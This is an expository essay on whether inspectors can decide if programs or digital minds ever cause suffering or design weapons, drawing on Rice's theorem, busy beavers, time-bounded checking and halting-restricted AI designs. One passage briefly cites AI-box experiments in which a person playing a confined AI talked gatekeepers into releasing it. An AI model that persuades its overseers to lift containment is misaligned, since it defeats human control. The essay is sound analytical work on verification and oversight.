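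Fox suspects that containment is undecidable. As evidence, he cites experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in a text chat and persuaded three out of five human gatekeepers to let him out. The experiments show that people can be persuaded, which has no bearing on whether a procedure could classify programs correctly.

His own theorem is that a non-semantic trait is undecidable if it includes every program for at least one function, plus a finite, non-zero number of other programs. This rarely applies, because if a program has an ordinary trait, so do infinitely many trivially padded versions of it, and the number of other programs is therefore almost never finite. He also gives "has n states and stops on every input" as an example of an undecidable non-semantic trait. In the proof, he supposes that this trait is decidable for each n, and then assumes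 that a single procedure works for all n, which doesn't follow. Turing's printing problem would have been an example without this problem.

### Hertel's detector of consciousness

Hertel doesn't define consciousness, but he tries to prove limits on detecting it. He assumes that some computations are conscious, that ordinary software such as word processors isn't, and that any simulation of a conscious computation is also conscious. A detector, in his sense, takes a program and an input and always correctly determines whether the program is conscious at any point while running on that input.

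He proves that no detector can do this if it is incapable of consciousness. The proof adapts the standard argument about the halting problem. Given a detector, write:

```
D(p):
    use the detector to find out whether p is ever conscious
        when given its own text
    if the answer is yes, stop
    if the answer is no, run a small conscious program
```

When D runs on its own text, a detector that isn't conscious gives the wrong answer either way. If it answers yes, D stops after running only the detector, so nothing conscious has run. If it answers no, D runs the conscious program. A conscious detector could avoid the contradiction by answering yes, because running it would make D conscious.

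Prok (2016) had published the same argument nine years earlier, in *Life, The Mind, and Everything*. He listed four ways out of the contradiction: no program is conscious, the detector doesn't exist or sometimes returns no answer, the theory behind it is wrong about some programs, or the detector is itself conscious. He then claimed that any material theory of consciousness must be inconsistent or incomplete. This doesn't follow, because we could know exactly which physical processes are conscious and still have no general procedure for predicting whether a given program will ever start one.

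Hertel points out that the proof applies to any particular kind of experience, so a perfect detector of suffering would have to be able to suffer. The proof doesn't depend on the phenomenon being mental. He imagines that certain computations make the ghost of Napoleon appear, and shows that a detector of those computations would work only if running it could also make the ghost appear. The proof seems to cover the ban on designing weapons too, since simple bookkeeping doesn't design weapons, and simulating a mind that designs one produces the design.

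Hertel next shows that a detector is possible if it only has to determine whether a program becomes conscious within its first n steps. He also assumes that consciousness obeys laws of physics, and that a powerful enough computer can simulate the laws of physics and report which of them were involved. The detector simulates a physical computer running the program for n steps, and answers yes if the laws of consciousness were involved. Because simulated consciousness counts as consciousness, the detector becomes conscious whenever the program does. Using it to look for suffering is therefore no better than running the mind itself.

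Hertel then shows that the restricted question becomes unanswerable again if the detector is incapable of consciousness and must finish in slightly fewer than n steps. The shortfall is fixed at χ + p steps, where χ is the number the quickest conscious program needs and p is the number D needs for bookkeeping. The proof uses a version of D that wastes time where necessary so that it always takes exactly n steps. If the detector answers no, D still has just enough time to become conscious before step n. Hertel suggests that there may be an extreme threshold here, where taking away a few steps makes the problem unsolvable.

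These results are weaker than they look. The positive result rests on an assumption that nearly amounts to assuming a detector exists, since a simulator that flags when the laws of consciousness apply can already detect consciousness for as long as it runs. The proof adds only the instruction to run it for n steps.

The threshold is also unproven. The detector in the positive result has no time limit, and it would need far more than n steps to simulate the physics of a computer that takes n steps. The detector in the negative result must use fewer than n steps and be incapable of consciousness. Hertel acknowledges that he changed both conditions at once and that it would be better to change one at a time. The results compare a limit just under n steps with no limit at all, so they don't show what happens when a detector gains or loses a few steps.

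He is tempted to say of consciousness that it "takes one to know one". But he counts a detector as capable of consciousness if it is conscious on at least one input, and a programmer could make any detector meet that condition by having it run a small conscious program when the input is, say, 7. This wouldn't correct any of the detector's mistakes. To escape the contradiction, a detector would have to be conscious while examining D, and even then the proof gives no reason to think it would be right about other programs.

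Hertel's assumptions are also in tension. He says that a simulation of a conscious machine is conscious because it computes the same function. But he also shows that two programs can compute the same function when only one of them is conscious, and this is his reason for setting Rice's theorem aside. If computing the same function were enough, consciousness would be a semantic property and Rice's theorem would apply to it. He needs the more careful assumption that a simulation is conscious if it reproduces the original computation step by step.

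The most important weakness is in Hertel's reason for not proving more. He considers the template from the proof of Rice's theorem, which runs M on w and then runs a conscious program A. If the whole program were conscious exactly when M stops, this would rule out all detectors, conscious or not. Hertel rejects the argument because M could be any program, so it might itself be conscious while it runs forever, and a correct detector would then answer yes even though A never starts. He therefore only conjectures that no detector of any kind is possible. His objection is correct, but we can avoid it by replacing M with something that would not itself be conscious.

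### A search that does nothing wrong until it succeeds

A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients for which only whole-number solutions count. For example, x² = 2y² + 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, while x² = 2y² has no solution in positive whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, most of which was the work of Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no procedure can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution. They showed that a mechanical procedure can turn any program M and input w into a polynomial p for which

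p(x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has a solution in whole numbers if and only if M stops on w.

Now let B be a program that simulates a suffering person, and write:

```
T:
    go through all lists of whole numbers (x₁, …, xₖ), one by one
    if p(x₁, …, xₖ) = 0, run B
```

If the equation has a solution, T eventually finds it and runs B. Otherwise, T does arithmetic forever. So T breaks the suffering ban if and only if the equation has a solution, which it does if and only if M halts on w. A procedure that could tell, for every program, whether it ever causes suffering would therefore decide the halting problem.

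This argument assumes that searching by multiplying and adding whole numbers in this way causes no suffering. That premise only has to hold for searches that never succeed, because if a search succeeds, T runs B and breaks the ban anyway. The argument doesn't assume anything about whether the inspector or the detector is conscious. If we replace suffering with consciousness, it therefore proves the conjecture that Hertel left open. The premise then follows from his own assumption that ordinary software isn't conscious.

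James Jones showed in 1982 that a single polynomial of degree at most 4 in 58 unknowns is enough for every case, with only a few constants adjusted. All these searches could therefore share the same short loop. Anyone who denies that the search is innocent would have to believe that this loop suffers for some values of the constants even though it never finds a solution.

One possible argument for this belief is that the numbers the search goes through may already encode minds. The constants can be enormous numbers that describe M, and a solution, if there is one, encodes M's whole run. Tomasik discusses a similar worry about the digits of pi, which contain a description of your brain if every finite sequence of digits occurs in them, as mathematicians suspect but haven't proved. He isn't sure how much such a description would matter, since it would be a frozen snapshot. If coded snapshots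 did suffer, counting 1, 2, 3 and so on would eventually cause suffering too, because every finite code is a whole number. The ban would then forbid counting, which few people would want.

The premise also bears on whether suffering is semantic. The results about Diophantine equations cover outputs as well as stopping. For any program M there is a polynomial q such that M returns y on input w exactly if q(w, y, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has a solution in the remaining unknowns. Another program can therefore compute the same function as M just by searching for numbers that solve this equation and returning y. That program would be hopelessly slow, but if such searches are innocent, every program that suffers has a twin that computes the same function without suffering. The lookup table was a twin of this kind for a limited set of messages, and the search has no such limit. Hertel lists it as an open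 problem whether every conscious program has an unconscious twin, and the answer is yes if arithmetic is innocent.

So the premise that exempts suffering from Rice's theorem also makes suffering undecidable. Someone might reject the premise because they think anything that computes the same function as a suffering mind must also suffer. That view treats suffering as a semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies directly. Nobody seems to have defended a position in between, on which some searches suffer and others don't for reasons unrelated to the function they compute. LaForge's conclusion may therefore be right for programs, even though his argument for it is wrong.

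For the weapons ban, let B be a mind that silently works out the recipe for a pathogen. The argument then assumes that solving equations isn't designing a weapon, which is even harder to deny, at least when the search finds nothing. An inspector could refuse every program that contains B's code, but would then also refuse many that would never have run it.

### Versions of Rice's theorem for process properties

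No theorem can show that every non-trivial process property is undecidable, because some are decidable. For example, an inspector can decide whether a program runs for more than 100 steps on input 5 by running it on that input for up to 101 steps. However, logicians have extended Rice's theorem to some properties that aren't semantic.

Andrea Asperti noticed that the usual proof shows more than the theorem claims (*The Intensional Content of Rice's Theorem*, 2008). If M stops on w, running it adds only a fixed amount of time to the template program, whatever the input. The template program then computes the same function as the known violator B, and its running time grows in the same way for larger inputs. Asperti used this to show that any property that depends only on a program's function and the rough growth of its running time is undecidable unless it is trivial. No procedure can therefore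 decide whether a program runs in polynomial time, a common standard for being reasonably fast.

This theorem applies to some of the traits that Fox discusses, if they depend only on what a machine computes and roughly how fast. But it doesn't cover suffering. A short conscious computation at the start of a program can change whether the program suffers, yet it adds only a fixed number of steps, so the program still computes the same function and its running time grows at the same rate.

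In *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem* (2019), Jean-Yves Moyen and Jakob Grue Simonsen extended the theorem from programs grouped by the function they compute to other groupings, and used this to get results about running time and memory. In principle, one could group programs by whether they ever suffer. But one would still need a mechanical way to build a program that falls into one group if M stops and the other if it doesn't. The search for a solution to an equation does this only on the premise that the search itself involves no suffering. No general theorem can supply that premise, because it is a claim about what suffering is.

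The template from the proof of Rice's theorem is thus more useful for these bans than the theorem itself. It works for any forbidden process, as long as the ban permits some family of computations for which no procedure can decide which ones stop. Arithmetic is such a family for nearly any ban somebody might want.

### Saying what the ban forbids

The argument about equations needs only one clear case of the forbidden process, B, and a family of clearly innocent searches. An inspector who must judge every program that arrives also needs a definition that settles the cases in between.

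There may be no fact about which computations produce suffering. Tomasik thinks that we have to choose what we mean by "suffering", and that the boundary will be fuzzy. He contrasts this with mass, since which things have mass, and how much, is a well-defined question. Someone who believes that suffering is a definite natural phenomenon will disagree, but would still have to find out which computations produce it before writing a test.

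Even a functionalist who knows which algorithm suffers has to say when a machine is running it. A computer's display of "11" could mean eleven in decimal or three in binary. Searle argued that, with a suitable way of matching molecules to symbols, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, and that a big enough wall was running any program. If any such matching counts, every program also runs the algorithm that suffers, so a ban on suffering would forbid every program.

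Tomasik answers by giving more weight to natural interpretations than to contrived ones. For example, suppose a video game character runs away when someone shoots at it, and its code lowers its reward when a bullet hits it. It's more natural to say that the character dislikes the bullets than that it enjoys them and runs away to savour them one at a time, because it has no code for any such thought. This seems sensible, but Tomasik doesn't define "natural" precisely, and says that we can usually recognise a strained interpretation when we see one. An inspector program would need an exact rule and, since he thinks that suffering comes in degrees, a threshold.

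The weapons ban raises different problems because whether a recipe produces a lethal pathogen depends on how real cells and bodies respond to it. No one can determine that from a mind's code alone. A mind with false beliefs about biology might design something harmless while trying to kill everyone, and another might accidentally design something deadly while trying to cure a disease. So "designs a weapon" isn't a property of programs until someone specifies which facts about the world to check the design against.

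Whether a computation counts as weapon design can also depend on its purpose. A mind that develops vaccines may have to work out which mutations would make a virus more dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had changed their machine-learning software for finding new medicines to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. The model of toxicity that the software needed to avoid toxic molecules was enough to find them. A ban on all such knowledge would forbid much of medicine, while a ban on harmful intent alone would require the inspector to work out intentions from code.

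A mind could also store a pathogen recipe in a private code. Fox assumes that someone has already sorted all texts into classified and unclassified. He concedes that one would also want to rule out any way of translating an unclassified text into a classified one, but says this condition is too general to enforce. Just as any big enough wall can be interpreted as running WordStar, any long enough text can be read as a recipe for a pathogen, given a suitable code.

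The legislators could settle all this by publishing a list of forbidden recipes and a decoding program, and declaring that a mind breaks the ban if the program, applied to the mind's memory at any step, returns something on the list. This would be a definite process property. If the decoding program always stops, anyone with access to the machine could check each step as it happened. But no general method could predict whether a mind will break the ban, because a mind might search for a solution to an equation and write down a recipe only if it found one. A mind could also design a pathogen that isn't on the list, or think about a listed one in a code the decoding program doesn't recognise, without breaking the ban as written.

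## The case that finite machines and time limits remove the problem

A search for solutions to an equation can go on forever, through larger and larger numbers, but no physical computer can run forever. Its memory is finite, and eventually it breaks down or somebody switches it off. One reply to the impossibility argument is therefore that Rice's theorem, and every proof of the same form, is about imaginary machines, and that a procedure can work out what any real machine will do.

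This is correct, and easy to prove. Whether it helps an inspector depends on how long the procedure takes.

### Why a finite machine repeats itself

Suppose a machine has m bits in total and no outside input, and each of its states determines the next. It has 2^m possible states, so within 2^m steps it must return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats itself. If it hasn't done X by then, it never will, so an inspector who runs it for 2^m steps gets a correct answer. This works for process properties as well as semantic ones, provided that somebody has defined which states count as X.

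If the machine takes input, the inspector can draw an arrow from each state to every state that some input could lead to, then look for a path from the current state to X. Pérez-Acle used graph methods to classify all 2,744 three-state machines of a simple type and found that 894 broke a rule against doing X.

The time needed grows very fast with m, the number of bits of memory. A machine with 300 bits, enough for about 37 letters of text, has 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A supercomputer running 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years to go through them, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. An ordinary phone has billions of bits of memory.

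However, 2^m steps is only an upper bound on how long the check takes. For example, a 300-bit counter could start at zero, add one at each step, and do X when every bit is 1. It would take about 2^300 steps to do X, but anyone who read its program would know that it eventually does. An inspector could check programs on finite machines if every program had a shortcut like this.

A time limit is often more useful than a memory limit. A program with 300 bits of memory can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture well past the numbers mathematicians have checked, so the memory limit alone doesn't settle whether it ever does X. But a machine running a billion steps per second completes about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps in a century. If the search needs a hundred steps for each even number, it reaches about 6 × 10¹⁶ in that time, and mathematicians have already checked every even number up to 4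 × 10¹⁸. An inspector could therefore approve the program to run for a century without knowing whether the conjecture is true.

### A program that consults its checker

The Goldbach program is easy to clear because other people have already done the search. In general, an inspector wants to read a program's code and work out, in far fewer than T steps, what the program does in its first T steps. Pérez-Acle proves in his Theorem 3 that no method can do this correctly for every program.

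Suppose that a checker D takes the text of a program and a number T, and always correctly determines whether the program does X within its first T steps. Write:

```
d:
    run D on the pair (d, T)
    if D answers "doesn't do X", do X
    if D answers "does X", stop
```

The program d refers to its own text, like the program q that a sound rulebook misses. Suppose D answers well before step T. If the answer is "doesn't do X", d does X before time runs out. If the answer is "does X", d stops without doing it. Either answer would be wrong, and D is never wrong, so D must still be running on d when the limit is nearly up.

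How close D's running time must come to T depends on some overheads. The program d needs a few steps to set up the question and act on the answer, and it may run D more slowly than D would run by itself. Under reasonable assumptions about the machine, D takes at least T/c steps once T is large, where c is a constant that depends on D. A checker might therefore be several times faster than the programs it checks, but it couldn't finish in, say, √T steps. An inspector can also use a faster computer, since the limit is on steps rather than seconds.

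The text of d is short because it contains only D, a few instructions and the number T. Adding one digit to T multiplies the checker's minimum work by about ten.

The proof adapts that of the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. They showed that a computer with sufficiently more time can solve problems it can't solve with less. Their proof also uses a program that simulates another program for a limited time and then does the opposite of what that program does.

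Pérez-Acle also built d for eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran d for all T steps was right every time and took T + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong every time. One of them ran d for T/2 steps, did not detect X and cleared d, but d did X at step T/2 + 3.

The proof has the same loophole for the suffering ban that Hertel found for conscious detectors. If running D causes suffering, D can output "does X" and be correct.

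### Memory limits

Pérez-Acle's conclusion that an infallible checker can need on the order of 2^m steps for a machine with m bits of memory doesn't follow from the proof, which shows only that some programs with short texts take many steps to check up to step 2^m. If T is 2^m, the text of d is only about m bits long, but d has to run D, and nothing limits how much memory D uses, so d may not fit into m bits of memory.

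Deciding whether a program that stays within m bits ever does X is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for these problems, but nobody has proved it. A proof would settle the open question of whether P equals PSPACE.

A second result, about memory, does hold. If D is right about every program that fits into m bits, D must use at least m bits, minus a constant that depends on the length of its code. If it used less, a version of d without the time limit would fit into m bits, and D would be wrong about it. Bostrom and Shulman's inspector could therefore have short public code, but to be infallible it would need about as much working memory as the largest minds it inspects.

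### One run or every input

Whether a check with a time limit T counts as easy can depend on how we write T. Complexity theorists compare the number of steps a method takes with the length of the question. If we write T in unary, as a row of T strokes, the question is at least T characters long, so running the program for T steps counts as fast. If we write T in binary, 10¹⁸ takes only 60 digits, and the same run counts as exponentially slow. Theorem 3 implies that no infallible method is fast when T is in binary. The run is the same in both cases, and a sure check takes roughly as many steps as the run, which is what matters to an inspector.

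Inputs make a bigger difference, because a mind that receives messages has a different run for each message, and so far the inspector has had to judge only one run. The lookup table for messages of 1,000 characters needed about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries, one for each message, so the inspector can't try them all, even if each run takes a millionth of a second.

If some message would make the mind do X, anyone can confirm this by running the mind once on that message. Finding the message may take very long, though, and nobody knows of equally short proofs that no such message exists. Verifying neural networks is NP-complete because of the same difficulty.

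We can know everything about a machine's run on one input and still not know whether it stops on every input. Among Turing machines with five states and two symbols that stop when started on a blank tape, the one that runs longest takes 47,176,870 steps. According to *An Automated Approach to the Collatz Conjecture* (2021), nobody at that time knew whether this machine stops on every input. The answer depends on a variant of the Collatz problem. In the original problem, one halves a whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Nobody has proved that repeating this always leads to 1. Pascal Michel's survey *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) lists many other record-holding machines for which determining the inputs they stop on depends on a problem of this type.

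### Small-scale versions of Rice's theorem

If we limit both running time and input length, we can replace a program with a Boolean circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates without loops that takes n bits and returns one bit. A simple mechanical procedure turns the time-limited program into a circuit that returns 1 exactly when the program does X at some step. Asking whether any input makes the program do X is then the same as asking whether any input makes the circuit return 1, a problem known as circuit satisfiability.

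The program's process property is now a semantic property of the circuit, so analogues of Rice's theorem for circuits are relevant to both bans, provided X is defined.

Every semantic property of circuits is decidable, because an inspector can try all 2ⁿ inputs to a circuit with n input bits. An analogue of Rice's theorem for circuits would therefore have to show that deciding such a property takes very long. *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) explains that this can't be true of every non-trivial semantic property. For example, an inspector can find out whether a circuit returns 1 on a particular input by running it on that input, even though no procedure can decide the same question for every program.

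Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan looked at properties that depend only on how many inputs make a circuit return 1, such as "none", "exactly seven" or "an odd number". Their main result, as Hemaspaandra and Rothe describe it in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, is that every non-trivial property of this kind is UP-hard. UP is a class of problems in which every "yes" has exactly one certificate that a fast procedure can verify. A fast method for deciding any of these non-trivial properties would give a fast method for every problem in UP, including finding the prime factors of large numbers, so it would break much of the encryption in use today.

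Hemaspaandra and Rothe extended the result to problems in which a "yes" may have up to a fixed number of certificates. They also showed that one natural way to strengthen it further would work only if two classes of problems were related in a way that most experts think unlikely. The property that matters for a ban is "none", meaning that no input satisfies the circuit. The evidence of difficulty is stronger for this property because circuit satisfiability is NP-complete.

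Researchers have also asked whether reading a circuit makes questions about its behaviour faster to answer. Someone who can only choose inputs and see outputs may have to try all 2ⁿ inputs to find out whether any of them gives 1, as *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) points out. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues conjectured a "scaled-down Rice's theorem", which others now call the Black-Box Hypothesis. It says that if a fast randomised method can determine a semantic property from the circuit, another fast method can determine it from inputs and outputs alone, given a bound on the circuit's size.

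Nobody has proved or refuted the hypothesis. If it is true, no fast method exists for circuit satisfiability, so proving it would also prove that P is not equal to NP, which is still an open problem. Barak and colleagues refuted a variant in which the method only has to be right about certain circuits. Their proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They built circuits whose code reveals information that testing them doesn't.

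*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) shows that refuting the original hypothesis also looks hard. Suppose a fast method could tell from a circuit whether an odd number of inputs make it return 1. To find out whether a circuit C ever returns 1, we add random conditions to it, using a technique that Valiant and Vazirani published in 1986. If C returns 1 on some inputs, there is a reasonable chance that exactly one of them meets the conditions. If C never returns 1, none does. Since one is odd and zero is even, the method would solve circuit satisfiability after enough tries.

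Impagliazzo and colleagues extend this to all counting properties, though the resulting method needs a modest amount of precomputed information for each input length. They conjecture that the hypothesis is false only if circuit satisfiability is fairly easy. *A Casual Tour* reports that most researchers believe solving circuit satisfiability takes exponential time.

Chapman and Williams proved a version of the hypothesis for very weak inspectors, circuits whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. Their proof reuses the template, replacing the halting problem with a function f that is too hard for the inspector. For any text y, they build a circuit that first computes f(y) and then, depending on the result, behaves like one of two fixed circuits, only one of which has the property. An inspector that recognised the property would in effect have computed f(y), which it can't do.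 But these inspectors can't tell whether a long text contains an odd number of 1s, so the theorem doesn't settle what a digital mind could do.

A proof rules out any great shortcut for infallible checks of a single long run, but the absence of one for checking all inputs to a short run is only a widely held belief.

### Settling every small program

The program d is contrived, so an inspector might hope that ordinary short programs are easier to check. Mathematicians have tested this by trying to determine whether each program up to a certain size halts.

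In 1962 Tibor Radó defined what is now called the busy beaver problem. It concerns all Turing machines with n states and two symbols, each started on a blank tape. Some stop and others run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that stops. If an inspector knew S(n), it would be the ideal time limit, because an n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never stop. A procedure that computed S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. But people have worked out individual values, including S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107, the last of which Allen Brady published in 1983.

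In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is 47,176,870. A five-state machine's table has only ten entries, but there are almost 17 trillion such tables. After leaving out duplicates and machines that differ only in entries they never use, the collaboration had to settle 181,385,789 machines.

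They wrote programs called deciders, each of which handles a large family of machines and gives up on the others. A machine's configuration is its tape, its position on the tape and its current state. Most deciders look for a set of configurations that contains the starting one but none in which the machine stops, and that no step leaves. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever, and a decider that finds the set proves this without running the machine.

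None of the deciders could settle thirteen of the machines, so each of these needed its own proof. One of them falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Hundreds of people took part in the discussions from 2022. In spring 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a complete Coq proof, which checks all the machines in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

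With six states, such an effort meets problems that nobody knows how to solve. A six-state machine called Antihydra in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly applies this rule:

x becomes 3x/2 if x is even, and (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd.

The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra stops if the sequence has ever contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues report that if odd and even numbers came up like heads and tails, the chance of it stopping would be less than 1 in 10^224,000,000. But the sequence isn't random, and nobody has proved that Antihydra never stops. Blanchard and colleagues call such machines Cryptids. Following what they describe as a tradition in the field, they predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

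By August 2026, 1,094 six-state machines remained unsettled, down from about 1,214 the year before. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, count 18 recognised Cryptids among them. They used an AI system based on Google's Gemini to find exact arithmetical rules for eleven more, and checked the rules with a proof assistant. Each of these machines stops if and only if its rules lead to a certain kind of result, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

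Deciding whether some slightly larger machines stop would require solving famous problems. *On the hardness of knowing busy beaver values BB(15) and BB(5, 4)* (2021) describes a 15-state machine that stops only if a conjecture by Paul Erdős about powers of 2 is false. A 25-state machine does the same for Goldbach's conjecture. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, it never stops, but this can't be proved from them. Others have since claimed a 432-state version, which Blanchard and colleagues list as awaiting verification.

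All these machines have an unlimited tape, and a defender of the finite view can fairly object that this is what makes some of them hard. Antihydra writes its number n as a row of n 1s, and the number grows by about half in each round. On a tape of a trillion cells, it would run out of room after about 63 rounds, and anyone can check with a spreadsheet that it doesn't stop before then. The conjecture about later rounds doesn't matter for the trillion-cell machine. For programs that use up memory quickly, a memory limit can make an unsolved problem trivial.

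It gives less help with programs that use little memory, as the Goldbach search shows. An exact answer may also take a lot of work even when it involves no hard mathematics. Researchers took decades to determine which five-state machines halt, although each machine has a program of ten entries and receives no input.

### Running the mind twice

With a time limit, an inspector can always resort to running the program. Ethereum, a network on which people run small programs that handle money, takes roughly this approach. Each instruction uses some amount of a unit called gas, and whoever submits a transaction sets a limit on how much gas it may use. If the program runs out of gas, the network stops it and undoes its effects, though the sender still pays the fee. Nobody has to predict whether a program will stop, because the gas limit ensures that it does. Many computers on the network carry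 out the same transaction and compare results.

Similarly, an inspector could copy a mind onto an isolated machine, run the copy for a day's worth of steps, and clear the mind for that day if the copy never does X. The check takes as much computing as running the mind for the day. Pérez-Acle points out that, by his theorem, no infallible check of the code can use much less in the worst case. Unless the inspector's machine is faster than the mind's, the mind has to wait a day for every day it is allowed to run.

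The copy must also receive the same inputs as the mind. An inspector who doesn't know what people will say to the mind tomorrow can clear it only for conversations already tested on the copy. The inspector could instead record the day's inputs and run the copy on them afterwards. That would show whether the mind broke the ban, but too late to prevent it.

For the weapons ban, re-running the program is at least safe if the isolation holds. The copy may work out the recipe for a pathogen, but the inspector can then erase everything on the machine, much as Bostrom and Shulman's inspector discards its own memories.

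Like Hertel's time-limited detector, re-running a mind to enforce the suffering ban can cause the suffering it is meant to detect. Refusing the mind afterwards only prevents that suffering from happening again. The inspector could stop the copy as soon as the suffering begins, but could do the same with the original without making a copy.

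## The case for allowing only programs built to be checked

An inspector has to resort to running a copy of a mind because any program may arrive for inspection. Legislators could instead allow only programs from a class for which some quick check works, and the inspector would refuse all others without trying to understand them. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only procedures that sort all programs correctly.

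For a ban on output, a class of this kind can leave room for a great deal. Take any program p and write:

```
F(x):
    run p on x
    if p returned X, return 0
    otherwise, return what p returned
```

F never returns X, whatever p does, and anyone can see this from its last two lines. If p never returns X, F computes the same function as p. So no program of this form breaks the ban, and together these programs compute every function the ban permits. An inspector who accepted only programs of this form would reject many harmless ones, but adding the two lines would make any of those acceptable.

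This doesn't work for a ban on what happens inside a mind, because p may have designed a weapon before F compares anything with X. For such a ban, the inspector needs programs whose inner workings are easy to follow. How limiting this requirement is depends on how much these programs can still do.

### A ladder of languages

Finite automata are the easiest programs to check. A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed set of states, all listed in its text. Its final state determines its answer. For example, an automaton with two states can tell whether a text has an even number of letters. To find out whether an automaton ever gives a certain answer, on inputs of any length, an inspector only has to follow the transitions from the starting state and see whether they lead to a state that gives that answer. (A computer with m bits of memory is also a finite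 automaton, but it can have up to 2^m states, too many to list.) Automata are also very limited. None can tell, for texts of every length, whether each opening bracket has a matching closing one, because that requires counting arbitrarily high.

Loop-bounded programs, which set the number of repetitions of each loop before entering it, always stop. They can handle numbers of any size, and they compute the primitive recursive functions, which include nearly everything people want computed. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, notes that a function is primitive recursive if some program computes it in a number of steps bounded by a primitive recursive function.

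Some properties remain undecidable even when every program is guaranteed to halt, as we saw from the program T′, which runs M for n steps and returns X if M has stopped. Matos shows that for primitive recursive functions, "returns 0 on some input" is confirmable but not decidable, and "returns 0 on every input" isn't confirmable. For "returns 0 on exactly one input" and "returns every number on some input", no procedure can confirm either a yes or a no in general.

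Even very simple loops can make it impossible to decide whether two programs compute the same function. Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie found in 1967 that no procedure can decide this for loop-bounded programs with loops nested two deep. Dennis Tsichritzis showed in 1970 that a procedure can decide it if neither program has a loop inside another loop.

Reading the code of a program that always stops can still reveal things that testing can't. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, characterises exactly which properties are confirmable for classes like the primitive recursive functions or the functions computable in polynomial time. Suppose the programs in the class are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and h is a computable function that grows slowly but without limit. A function has the property in question if, for every n, its first n values agree with those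 of some program numbered h(n) or lower. No number of tests can confirm this, because the next value may break the pattern. But an inspector who has program number 1,000 knows that it agrees with itself, so the inspector only needs to check the finitely many n for which h(n) is below 1,000. Hoyrup proves that every confirmable property of these functions is built up from properties like this one and conditions on finitely many values. "Never returns X" isn't among them, as T′ shows.

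Total typed languages, such as Agda, can guarantee more about a program, but they require more work from the author. A type describes what a piece of program takes and returns, and in these languages it can be as precise as "returns an even number on every input". The author writes the program together with a proof that it has its type, and a type checker verifies the proof. The checker also rejects any function that it can't confirm will stop. It can always decide whether a given text has a given type, but whether a program without such a type returns only even numbers remains undecidable.

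Every language whose programs all stop leaves out some functions. If such a language contained an interpreter for itself, a program E for which E(p, x) = p(x) for every program p in the language, it would also contain D(x) = E(x, x) + 1. Running D on its own text would then give D(D) = D(D) + 1, which is impossible because D(D) is a number. So requiring every program in a language to stop excludes some functions that could be computed by programs that always stop, whereas the ban on returning X excluded no function that complied with it.

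Universal languages, such as Python, can express every program, and Rice's theorem applies to them in full.

| Class of programs | Does it stop on every input? | Does it return X on input 5? | Does it ever return X? | Do two programs compute the same function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Always | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Loop-bounded and total typed programs | Always | Decidable | Only a yes is confirmable | Only a no is confirmable |
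| Universal languages | Neither answer is confirmable | Only a yes is confirmable | Only a yes is confirmable | Neither answer is confirmable |

### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties and requiring each system to halt after finitely many steps. They made the proposal in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and expanded it in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They restrict systems this way because no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary AI always satisfies a judge, a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They claim that if halting is decidable for a system, so are its alignment and other non-trivial properties.

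This is false as a general claim, since loop-bounded programs always halt and "ever returns X" is still undecidable for them. Melo and colleagues' own example can be checked mainly because its input length is fixed. A feed-forward neural network takes exactly L bits and passes them through a fixed number of layers, so an inspector can try all 2^L inputs. Matos proved a related result about whether a primitive recursive function returns 0 on some input, when the only inputs allowed are values of another fixed function g. The question is undecidable if and only if g has infinitely many values.

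A better version of the claim is true of AI agents. Melo and colleagues worry about agents that call a network in a loop and read something new in each round, and they want every agent to reach a state that no further input can make it leave. If an agent reads L bits per round and always stops eventually, no matter what it reads and even if the input never ends, then there is some number of rounds it never exceeds. This is because a tree with finitely many branches at each point and no endless path is finite (König's lemma). An inspector can therefore run the agent on all possible inputs until every branch has stopped, and so decide any well-defined property of its runs, including process properties. T′ is not a counterexample, because it takes a number of any length and would read forever if the digits kept coming.

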